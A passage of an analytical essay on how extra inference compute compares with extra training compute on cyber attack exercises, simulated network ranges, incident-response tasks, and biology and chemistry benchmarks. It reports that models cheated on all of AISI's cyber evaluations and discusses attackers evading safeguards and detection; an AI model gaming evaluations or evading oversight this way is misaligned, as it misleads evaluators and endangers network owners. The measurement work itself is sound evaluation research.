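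The two gpt-oss models provide a partial check on HealthBench Hard. OpenAI reports scores of 22.8, 26.9 and 30.0 points for the larger model at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and 9.0, 12.9 and 10.8 for the smaller one. The smaller model's best score is 9.9 points below the larger one's worst, so r is close to zero, as it was for this pair on the full benchmark. The larger model still gained 7.2 points between low and high effort. The AISI runs could not show such a gain because every model reasoned at a high setting from its first answer, and the plateau begins only after that.

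## Cyber tasks: attack exercises, simulated networks and defence

Unlike HealthBench conversations, most cyber exercises let a model check its work as it goes. A captured flag proves success, and a failed command usually returns an error that helps the model choose its next step. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that hacking might belong to their class of tasks with the longest span, 5 to 6 OOMs of inference. AISI's cyber data show the range of inference over which returns have continued so far, but they give the exchange rate only indirectly because the models' training compute is again unknown.

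### Exercises: success rises with the logarithm of tokens

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described an experiment run with Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models. The experiment tested evaluators' assumption that larger budgets would change little, because earlier models soon lost track of their work or got stuck. The two organisations gave models released before and during November 2025 much larger budgets than usual on some of their private exercises. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (a turn is one model output and the result of the action it requests).

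Success rates rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Newer models gained more than older ones. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a gain of 18 points per order of magnitude, compared with 11.7 on FrontierMath. AISI warns that it ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely and that the scaffold may account for some of the gain.

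*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* extends the curves to ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on 71 exercises with five runs each. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models almost always gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens. As with AlphaCode, an older model therefore falls further behind as the target score rises, and the number of tokens it needs to catch up grows faster than the score.

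The curves for the newest models will soon flatten because the suite has too few tasks hard enough to test them. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), only six of its tasks take a skilled person eight hours or more. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI lifted the cap. A plateau on this suite would therefore reflect how easy the tasks are for these models, not a limit on what more inference can do.

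### Simulated networks: long chains of steps

Single exercises each test one skill. To test whether a model can combine skills, AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and its score is the number of steps it completes.

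No model finished the range with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports the first complete runs. With up to 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

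Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The Decoder reported AISI's initial count for GPT-5.5 as 2 complete runs in 10, and AISI later gave 3 in 10.

The average number of steps completed is a steadier measure, and it kept rising with tokens for three of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues analysed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low average, probably because it could not complete the next steps. The later version of Mythos Preview levelled off near the top of the scale, although AISI had found the earlier version still improving at 100 million tokens. r is close to zero on both plateaus.

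### How many more tokens an older model needs

An evaluator without training figures can still measure how many times more tokens an older model needs to match a newer one's performance. The token gap g is this ratio in orders of magnitude (OOMs).

McFadyen and colleagues fitted a regression to the output tokens that models used on those of the 71 exercises they had solved in at least two of five runs. Tokens per solved task fell by 0.6 OOM from the oldest model, OpenAI's o3, to the newest, Mythos Preview. On a typical exercise that both can solve, o3 therefore needs about four times as many tokens as Mythos Preview, and g is 0.6 for a year of progress. The reduction on cyber exercises was the largest among the six benchmarks in the analysis, while on TerminalBench it was only about 1.5x.

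According to the regression formula, the saving was greater on harder exercises. The paper's note on interpreting the coefficients states the opposite, apparently by mistake. The result was less stable when the researchers refitted the regression to tasks that every model had solved.

The factor of four leaves out exercises the older model did not solve. In the same analysis, moving from the oldest model to the newest raised the share of exercises solved in at least two runs by an estimated 49 percentage points. On those additional exercises, 50 million tokens were not enough for the older model, and the data don't show whether a larger budget would be.

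AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) tested GLM-5.2, a model whose parameters anyone can download. On single exercises, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and still did at 50 million. On The Last Ones, a simulated network range, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The token gap between the two models is therefore about zero on the exercises and the first third of the range. After that, no budget up to 100 million tokens closes it. AISI cannot tell whether a particular step was too hard for GLM-5.2 or whether the model could not sustain such a long plan. Either way, the gap measured on short exercises did not carry over to a long attack, even within cyber.

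AISI's time horizons give another estimate. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI's later summary reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens (1.3 OOMs) lengthened one recent model's cyber horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and that of the best current models from about 2 hours to 14. With the budget fixed at the smaller size, the best models' horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months, so these sixfold and sevenfold gains would take 12 to 13 months. Twenty times the tokens is therefore equivalent to about a year of progress, and g for one year is about 1.2.

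This estimate is fragile. The longest exercise in the suite takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation, and in May AISI had written that without the 2.5-million cap, success rates were too high to calculate horizons. The estimated doubling time also fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded the faster trend.

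Converting a token gap into an exchange rate requires knowing how much training separates the two models. If the newer model took T OOMs more training compute and had no other improvements, r would be T/g. Newer models also have better data and methods, so the true r is higher than T/g. The table gives this lower limit for three values of T.

| Measure of a year's progress | Token gap g (OOMs) | Lower limit of r if T = 0.3 | If T = 0.7 | If T = 1.0 |
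|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per solved exercise | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 80% time horizon | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A value of 0.7 would mean that training compute kept growing at the 5x a year seen for pre-training up to 2024, which nobody outside the companies can confirm for these models. The resulting limits, 0.6 and 1.2, are compatible with the rates from Hex, mathematics and code, but also with much higher rates. The two rows differ by a factor of two because one counts only tasks that the older model can solve, while the other also counts how reliably a model succeeds.

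AISI describes the two versions of Mythos Preview as iterations of the same model, so the later one probably took little more total training compute than the earlier one. Yet it finished a range that the earlier version could not. Dividing a very small T by any sizeable token gap gives a lower limit near zero, which would reveal almost nothing about the value of tokens on cyber tasks.

### Longer tasks and more tokens on the same task

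AISI's power law between human time and tokens seems more likely to carry over from software to cyber. The fit uses the successful run with the fewest tokens on each task. It covers 78 of AISI's cyber exercises, attempted by 11 models, and METR's 211 software tasks, attempted by 20 models.

The Last Ones was not one of the 78 exercises, so it can be used as a rough check on the relation. AISI reports exponents of 0.7 to 1.0, which means a 20-hour task should need 8 to 20 times the tokens of a one-hour task. The minimum observed on the range was 30 million tokens, which implies 1.5 million to 3.7 million tokens for one hour of expert work. AISI says that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens, so the relation holds up reasonably well when extended from exercises to a network.

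AISI's other examples fit the relation less well. It estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a week of work takes billions, about a million times as many. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so the fitted exponents imply an increase of only 230 to 2,400 times. The relation may steepen for long tasks, or the examples may describe typical runs instead of those that use the fewest tokens. AISI has announced a full paper on the fit but has not yet published it.

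The software relation is probably good enough for setting a token budget for a cyber task. Going from one hour to 20, the lowest and highest exponents give token estimates that differ by a factor of 2.5, which a generous budget easily covers. But AISI does not give separate exponents for cyber and software in its summary, and it reports large variation around the trend.

Human completion time is also an uneven measure of how hard tasks are for AI models. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its cyber tasks and relied on their estimates for the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's software tasks and found that difficulty for AI models hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are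 tenfold increases. If difficulty is similarly flat over some range of cyber tasks, the doubling time used to convert tokens into months of progress would be too short for long tasks, and the token gap for a year of progress would be overstated.

The power law also makes the curves harder to interpret, because Redwood Research's distinction between inference scaling and larger tasks that simply use more compute applies here. Suppose a suite's tasks are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from one minute to 12 hours, and a model solves each task as soon as its token budget covers the minimum that task needs. The minimum would span 2.0 to 2.9 OOMs of tokens across the suite, and the score would rise in a straight line by 35 to 50 points per OOM. Yet extra tokens beyond the minimum would not help on any one task. A straight line of the kind AISI found can therefore arise without any inference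 scaling in Redwood's sense.

Horizon curves have the same ambiguity. As *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues, results across many different tasks cannot separate changes in the chance of failure during a run from differences between the tasks, but repeated runs on the same task can. AISI has at least five runs of each exercise, so it could draw a curve for each task and check how much of the rise comes from completing longer tasks and how much from succeeding more often on the same ones.

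If tokens were the only constraint, the power law implies that 20 times the tokens should lengthen the horizon by 20 to 70 times, but AISI measured an increase of 6 or 7 times. This suggests that models also fail long cyber tasks for reasons that a larger token budget does not remove, at least at 80% reliability.

This elasticity means that horizon ∝ tokens^0.6. The exponent is the numerator of an exchange rate r that does not depend on a score scale, and the denominator would be the matching exponent for training compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains why such an exponent should exist. If a task has n steps and each fails with a small probability ε, the chance of completing all of them is about e^(−nε). Holding that chance fixed, a tenfold drop in ε allows a task ten times as long. Since error rates tend to fall as a power of training compute, the horizon should grow as a power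 of it too. Earlier work on software tasks found this, though it inferred some horizons from benchmark scores. If the exponent for cyber were 1, r would be 0.6, and if it were 0.5, r would be 1.2. Nobody appears to have measured it for cyber tasks, and using the software exponent would assume that results carry over between domains, which is the question here.

### Attack and defence

*Beyond Success Rate* tested several of the same models on both attack and defence. For attack, it used the 39 challenges of Cybench, with three runs each. For defence, it used 31 questions from BOTS v1, in which an agent searches the records of two simulated incidents, a defaced website and a ransomware infection, to establish what happened. After a wrong answer, the agent loses points and sees a hint. The agents did not know their budgets.

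DeepSeek v4 Flash, an inexpensive Chinese model, gives the cleanest comparison because it had a higher and a lower budget on each side.

| | Attack (Cybench) | Defence (BOTS v1) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower budget per task | 76.1% at $0.80 | 73.0% at $2.10 |
| Higher budget per task | 86.4% at $2.10 | 73.9% at $4.20 |
| Gain per OOM of spending | 25 points | 3 points |

The defence gain is indistinguishable from zero (uncertainty interval −4.9 to +6.9 points). However, the budgets do not match, and defence might also have shown a steeper slope between $0.80 and $2.10. In addition, 14 of 93 runs could not use the larger defence budget because they hit a separate limit on the number of messages.

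Attack and defence differ similarly in how many tool calls, such as running a command or searching the logs, models make before their scores level off. In defence, the strongest models came close to their best score within about 20 calls per question, while DeepSeek v4 Flash made over 100 and levelled off at a lower score. In attack, most models levelled off within about 50 calls, but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new challenges after 800. The benefit of spending more on attack also varied by model. On Cybench, GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the challenges and gained only 2.6 points from spending beyond $0.80, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 gained 18.8.

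The paper's explanation is that extra money in attack tasks pays for longer exploration and more chances to recover from a false start, while in defence tasks it often pays for more searches after the agent has already missed the relevant record. A wrong search in an incident log returns plausible results instead of an error, so the agent has little reason to go back.

Some of the flatness may instead come from models remembering the answers. BOTS v1 has been public since 2017, and without access to the logs, Opus 4.8 earned 50.0% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 54.9%. A model that already knows an answer needs few searches to give it. The handicap for defence may therefore be partly an artefact of the benchmark, and a private set of incidents could produce a steeper curve.

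In defence, a better model helped far more than a larger budget. Opus 4.8 scored 93.9%, about 20 points above DeepSeek v4 Flash, which gained less than a point from doubling its budget. On Cybench, GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek v4 Flash by 7.7 points. At its measured slope, DeepSeek v4 Flash would close that gap by doubling its spending. The leading models differ between the two tasks, the amounts of training are unknown, and memorised answers may have widened the defence gap. Still, the comparison suggests that r is considerably lower for investigating incidents than for attack exercises, although the two tasks share most of their subject matter.

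Refusals can also distort measurements of the training slope on attack tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% on Cybench because it refused 90.6% of the runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused all 117. Their developers had trained them to decline such work or added filters to block it. By these scores, the newer models are worse than the older ones, which would make the denominator of r negative. An attacker who can remove or evade the safeguards faces a different slope, so an evaluator would need versions of both models without safeguards.

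### Exercises and real operations

Every curve so far comes from a setting in which a failed attempt only uses up tokens. AISI notes that its ranges have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for actions that would set off an alert. A real network may have all three, and its owner may also repair a weakness or change a password during an attack.

A small extension of the earlier formula for repeated attempts shows why this matters. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt has a probability d of being noticed, after which the owner closes the opening and the attack is over. With unlimited attempts, the chance of success is no longer 100% but

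P = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Attempts | p = 1%, never noticed | p = 1%, noticed 10% of the time | p = 10%, noticed 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.3% | 46% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.2% | 53% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 9.2% | 53% |

Detection has much the same effect as an imperfect checker. The exchange rate is nearly unchanged for the first few attempts, then drops to zero after a few dozen. Better training that raises p tenfold lifts the ceiling on the chance of success from 9% to 53%, which the weaker model can't match with any number of extra attempts. Measuring the exchange on undefended ranges would therefore give about the right rate for small budgets but a badly wrong span for large ones.

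The ceiling applies to one target. An attacker who does not care which organisation falls victim can move on after each failure, so the number of successes keeps growing with the number of attempts. The calculation also uses a fixed chance of detection. A more capable model might trigger fewer alerts, which would raise the value of training, and a model might use extra tokens to plan more carefully before acting, which would raise the value of inference. There is no public measurement of either effect.

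Much of the work behind an attack takes place away from the target. Someone looking for a flaw in widely used software can examine a private copy for as long as the budget lasts, with a clear test of success and nobody watching. The exercise curves should describe this work fairly well, but they are a poor guide to the work done on a live network.

Scores for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, show a similar split. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in 100% of attempts at individual tasks, both in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94% and 85%. On evasion (avoiding detection), Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. OpenAI's changes between the two models improved the skills that exercises reward but barely affected evasion. If the same were true of training compute alone, the denominator of r for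 evasion would be near zero, making the rate large and meaningless.

A captured flag proves that the model obtained the string, but not that it used the intended attack. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Longer runs give a model more time to find shortcuts as well as solutions, so some of the gain from large budgets could come from shortcuts. AISI did not state in its summary how often cheating changed a score.

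How far the results extend to defended systems is in dispute, even for the newest model. Irregular found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Both can be true, since a system can be well protected without being fully hardened. AISI is building ranges with active monitoring and incident response. Performance curves by token budget on those ranges would show directly how much of the span remains when failed attempts can trigger detection and a response.

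## Biology and chemistry questions answered in writing

Someone who asks a virology question usually can't tell whether the written answer is right, and there is no flag or error message to check it against, as there is in a hacking exercise. Extra attempts should therefore help less than in cyber tasks. Few researchers have plotted scores on written biology and chemistry tests against the amount of inference used, so it is hard to say how much less.

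### The tests and who checks the answers

Many of the tests are multiple choice. WMDP covers knowledge that could help someone build weapons, including biological ones. LAB-Bench covers practical skills in biology research. One part of LAB-Bench, ProtocolQA, has 82 questions, according to *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). ProtocolQA's writers introduced errors into published laboratory protocols by changing or omitting steps, and the model has to find the problem.

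Other tests focus on troubleshooting. Virologists wrote and reviewed the 279 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which are about experiments that have gone wrong and exclude explicitly hazardous material. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider a priority. In the multiple-response versions of these tests, more than one option can be correct, which makes guessing harder. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), human experts scored 21.1% on the VCT questions that don't require images.

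In a third group of tests, models answer in free text, such as a plan or an explanation. A person or another model grades the answer against a rubric, as on HealthBench, or compares it with a reference. In chemistry, software can check some short answers. Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025), in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, built a test with answers of this kind, called ChemIQ. They contrast it with ChemBench, an older chemistry test in which about 93% of questions are multiple choice.

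| Test | Answer | Checker | Could a user apply the same check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (biology), ProtocolQA | One option | Answer key | No |
| VCT, HPCT | One or more options | Answer key written by experts | No |
| ChemBench | Mostly one option | Answer key | No |
| ChemIQ | Number, name or structure | Chemistry software | For some questions |
| Plans and advice | Free text | Person or model with a rubric | Only with expert knowledge |

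The last column matters most for the exchange rate. For the first three rows, scoring only the best of many attempts would overstate how much extra inference helps a user who doesn't have the answer key.

### What reasoning adds on biology tests

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* tested larger budgets than most studies, but none of its seven benchmarks was a dedicated biology or chemistry test. There appears to be no published curve of score against tokens for VCT, HPCT or LAB-Bench. The closest evidence compares answering immediately with reasoning first. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the best of several reasoning prompts raised the average score of five Claude models by 1 point on WMDP's biology questions, 7 on ProtocolQA, 7 on the text-only VCT, 17 on CloningScenarios (LAB-Bench questions about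 multi-step DNA work) and 25 on GPQA.

So the gain on VCT is closer to the gain on WMDP, which mostly tests recall, than to the gain on GPQA. If reasoning used 100 times as many tokens as a direct answer, a gain of 7 points would be 3.5 points per tenfold increase, compared with about 30 for o1 on the AIME.

Even the 7 points may be too high. The text-only VCT has about 100 questions, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. Taking the best of several prompts also favours reasoning. If each prompt's score had a random error of 3 points, the best of nine equally good prompts would look 4 or 5 points better than it was. An evaluator who wants an inference slope for VCT would need many runs per question, and the slope would still describe only these questions.

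### The argument for a rate near zero

More training might teach a model a fact it hasn't learned, but longer reasoning can't. On a question that depends on such a fact, r is zero because its numerator is zero and its denominator is positive.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, state this argument as a theorem. Suppose that a question has m equally likely answers, none of which can be deduced from general patterns. Let I be the information, in bits, that the trained model holds about the right one. However long the model reasons and however many answers it samples,

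accuracy ≤ (I + 1) / log₂(m)

With 1,024 possible answers, log₂(m) is 10, so a model with 2 bits of information about the answer can't be right more than 30% of the time. No amount of inference would raise that limit, but training that increased the information to 5 bits would raise it to 60%.

Experiments by Zhao and colleagues mostly agree. The researchers gave 14 reasoning models fact questions from three benchmarks, without search tools, and varied how long the models reasoned. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. Only Google's two Gemini 2.5 models improved consistently, which the researchers attribute to the smallest budgets often cutting off the models' reasoning. On a benchmark of short questions, both models gained over 6 points between 256 and 1,024 tokens but did not improve further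 at 2,048.

Longer reasoning also led some models to give more wrong answers. The researchers had told most of the models to admit when they didn't know. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b attempted many questions that it had declined at low effort, and these questions accounted for 95% of its new wrong answers on the short questions. In one example, it began with a tentative date, invented supporting details and became fairly sure of a wrong answer. A score that counts only correct answers would stay flat here, although the model's answers had become less reliable.

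Accuracy can also fall as a model reasons for longer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to produce this effect. One added irrelevant numerical statements to a trivial counting question. Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% correct to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer, and DeepSeek R1 fell from 70% to 30% when there were five such statements. On ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high.

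Results on these tasks show that the inference slope can be negative when a question contains plausible but irrelevant details. A description of a failed experiment may contain many such details, but Gema and colleagues did not test troubleshooting questions. None of the tasks tests factual knowledge, so the results don't support the argument about missing facts.

### Facts that a model stores but can't recall

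Under the theorem, what a model has stored limits its accuracy, but a model may have stored more than it can readily recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it given the original passage up to that point, and as known if the model could answer differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without thinking first.

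Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. For the strongest models, this would add roughly 10 to 21 points. Larger models stored more facts but didn't necessarily recall them better. More pre-training might therefore add little on these questions while inference adds a lot, which would make r large.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) examined how reasoning helps models answer questions that require no working out. They switched reasoning on and off in three models and sampled up to 100 answers per question. With reasoning on, the models gave correct answers that repeated sampling with it off did not produce. Part of the effect came from computation alone. Replacing the model's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length raised accuracy on one benchmark from 20.6% to 26.2%. Most of the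 rest came from related facts that the model wrote down while reasoning, which made the answer easier to retrieve. When those facts were wrong, the final answer was more likely to be wrong.

These results are compatible with the flat curves that Zhao and colleagues found, because the gains come early. With the repeated phrase, results on the same benchmark improved up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined up to 16,000. Zhao and colleagues note that some thinking can still be better than none, but that the return to further thinking flattens. An evaluator who tests a reasoning model at its normal setting has probably already captured most of this gain. An attacker with 100 times the tested budget would gain almost nothing by using it for longer thinking.

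In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, less capable models also gained more from reasoning. On recall questions, r should therefore shrink as models improve, unless the returns to training shrink as fast. In cyber exercises, by contrast, newer models gain more from each extra token.

Some of the flatness may come from how developers train models to reason. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding "think step-by-step" to the question raised gpt-oss-20b's scores by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of fact questions but did not help on mathematics. The paper attributes this to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which has already taught models to reason well in mathematics but less well when recalling facts. Training on recall could steepen the inference slope, though gains of about one point from the prompt don't suggest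 a large effect.

Wikipedia is a favourable case because developers are likely to include it in their training data. Troubleshooting relies largely on practical experience that laboratories seldom write down, and a model can't store what its training data lack. The argument for a rate near zero is therefore stronger for this kind of knowledge than for the facts that Calderon and colleagues tested.

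### Search, troubleshooting and exams that are nearly full

The theorem does not cover a model with a search tool, because the model can retrieve information it never stored. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on questions whose answers are hard to find. With search, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens did not change accuracy.

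Supplying the relevant text has a large effect in chemistry as well. *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) used questions that require combining several facts. The best model given the relevant text answered 84% correctly, and the best model without it answered 48%. These were different models, and the second had helped to write the questions, so the gap doesn't measure how much documents would help either one. The first model was also given the right text, which a user would have to find.

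Search helps only to the extent that the needed knowledge has been published. It also makes extra training less useful, because a model that can look up a fact has less need to have stored it. Both effects raise r, so an evaluator who tests written questions without tools measures a lower rate than an attacker with internet access would have.

Troubleshooting also involves reasoning, because it requires working out which of several possible faults fits the observations. Most real tests mix this with recall. Suppose, hypothetically, that ten times the training adds 10 points to a troubleshooting test, 6 from better knowledge and 4 from better reasoning, while ten times the inference adds 3 points, all from reasoning. Then r is 0.3, and an attacker with 100 times the tested inference budget gains the equivalent of 4x the training compute, compared with 25x under Ord's rule. If a search tool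 let the same inference add another 3 points by finding facts, r would be 0.6 and the gain 16x. Missing knowledge therefore lowers the rate, but not to zero unless the whole test depends on recall.

The 7-point gains on ProtocolQA and VCT are consistent with these mixed results, but the tests are so small that the gains are also consistent with almost no benefit from reasoning.

Curves can also be flat because models have nearly mastered the exam. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark from 22 research groups, reports accuracy of up to 90% on its multiple-choice questions. Reviewers examined the questions that were easiest and hardest for models and withdrew 21 of about 380 as needing revision or removal. If similar faults remain among the others, the highest achievable score is below 100%. When scores are this close to the maximum, neither training nor inference compute adds much and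 r means little, as is the case near perfect play in Hex.

That objection applies best to WMDP-style exams, where a rate near zero also seems most plausible. It doesn't apply to VCT, on which experts score about 21%, or to the fact questions in Zhao and colleagues' study, on which models still made many mistakes.

### Chemistry

Chemistry has at least one well-measured curve, and it looks more like the curves for mathematics than those for biology. ChemIQ is a set of 816 computer-generated questions about organic molecules. The tasks include counting atoms, naming a molecule, predicting the product of a reaction and working out a structure from spectroscopic data. The molecules appear in SMILES, a notation that writes a structure as a line of text. Runcie and colleagues ran the same models at several reasoning settings, without tools.

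| Model and setting | Average output tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low | 1,635 | 27.2% |
| o3-mini, medium | 7,606 | 43.4% |
| o3-mini, high | 19,148 | 56.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, budget 1,024 | 905 | 19.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, budget 8,192 | 12,009 | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, budget 32,768 | 13,283 | 55.5% |

OpenAI's o3-mini gained about 28 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, close to the 30 that Ord found for o1 on the AIME. Gemini's curve seems to level off after a budget of 8,192 tokens, but raising the budget fourfold increased the tokens it used by only 11%. As Runcie and colleagues point out, the model left most of the extra budget unused, so we can't tell from the data whether further reasoning would have helped.

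Longer reasoning improves scores on ChemIQ because most of its questions contain all the information needed to answer them. For example, a careful enough model can count the bonds between two atoms from the notation, even if it hasn't seen the molecule before. Reaction outcomes often can't be deduced this way. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) includes a test of predicting reaction outcomes and choosing catalysts. None of the models tested at several effort levels improved significantly with more reasoning, and many seemed to get worse. The paper attributes this to the models' lack of knowledge and intuition for standard organic reactions. It adds that simple statistical models can predict outcomes quite well, which suggests that relevant data matter more here than reasoning.

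On ChemIQ's own reaction questions, however, o3-mini scored 36% at low reasoning effort and 56% at high effort. Runcie and colleagues chose nine undergraduate-level reactions whose products can be worked out from the starting materials alone. Extra inference can therefore help a lot or hardly at all on questions about the same topic, depending on whether the answer can be worked out from the question.

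ChemBench scores are flat for other reasons, with GPT-4o at 61% and o1 at only 64%. More than a third of the questions concern medicinal chemists' preferences, which are hard to deduce, and most of the others can be answered partly by eliminating options. An evaluator using only ChemBench would conclude that inference adds little in chemistry, while using only ChemIQ would lead to the opposite conclusion.

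In parts of chemistry, users can also check answers with software. In ChemIQ, a chemical name counts as correct if a program can convert it back into the intended molecule, and a user could run the same program on each of the model's attempts. For predicted reaction products, ChemIQ compares the answer with a known one, which a user wouldn't have. Software checks also produce errors. DeepSeek R1 scored 24% under strict formatting rules and 50% after Runcie and colleagues wrote a program to extract its answers.

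Calculating r from these results requires the models' training compute. Runcie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than Pro. Flash needed about 1.2 times as many tokens as Pro to reach 21%, and about 3 times as many to reach 35%, its best score. Pro's best score was 55%. The token gap rose from about 0.1 to 0.5 OOM, so r was several times lower at the higher score, whatever the difference in training. The gap at 21% is small enough for sampling error to matter, but the fall in r matches the direction of the results from AlphaCode and the cyber exercises.

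Training a model specifically for chemistry is another way to raise scores, and *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained this way. Chemistry-trained models have so far done poorly on broader tests. In *MolecularIQ* (2026), which uses a program to check whether a proposed molecule has the required properties, no chemistry-trained model of 7 to 14 billion parameters scored above 17% on any type of requirement, and the reasoning models among them mostly scored close to zero. Chemistry models also did worse than large general ones on *oMeBench* (2025), a test of explaining reaction mechanisms step by step. GPT-5.5 led with a score of 42.6 out of 100 for matching the correct mechanism, and its score fell from 59.6 on easy reactions to 25.3 on hard ones.

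These models are much smaller than the general ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of chemistry data from that of size. It does suggest that evaluators estimating r should be cautious about counting specialised training at the same rate as general pre-training. A little compute spent on the right chemical data might improve reaction prediction more than a tenfold increase in general training, or it might not make up for a smaller model, as in these two benchmarks.

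## Laboratory work and computational design: slow or imperfect checks

Carrying out a written protocol shows whether it works, which no exam score can do. But the check takes hours or days, uses up materials and depends on the skill of the person doing it. In computational protein design, software scores candidates quickly, but some high-scoring candidates would fail in a test tube.

### A trial with novices at the bench

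*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help untrained people in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without instruction, using harmless materials, on five tasks that together model how a laboratory rebuilds a virus from its genetic sequence.

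Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they estimate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

Other results slightly favoured the models. On the task of growing cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people with models than without reached the step. In a post hoc analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an uncertainty interval of 0.74 to 2.62. *LLM Novice Uplift on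 Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported a much larger gain on biology tasks done entirely on a computer, where novices were about four times as accurate when they had models.

The trial gives no exchange rate, because it compares having a model with not having one. Participants also chose freely among models from three companies, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available partway through.

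The study's closest estimate of an inference slope comes from comparing people who chose to use different numbers of tokens. On the cell task, using one standard deviation more tokens per session was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, with an interval of 0.71 to 2.73. From a starting success rate of 68.8%, that would be a rise to 75%, with a range of 61% to 86%. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple relation between use and success, but the interval is too wide to rule one out. People who were stuck may also have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit.

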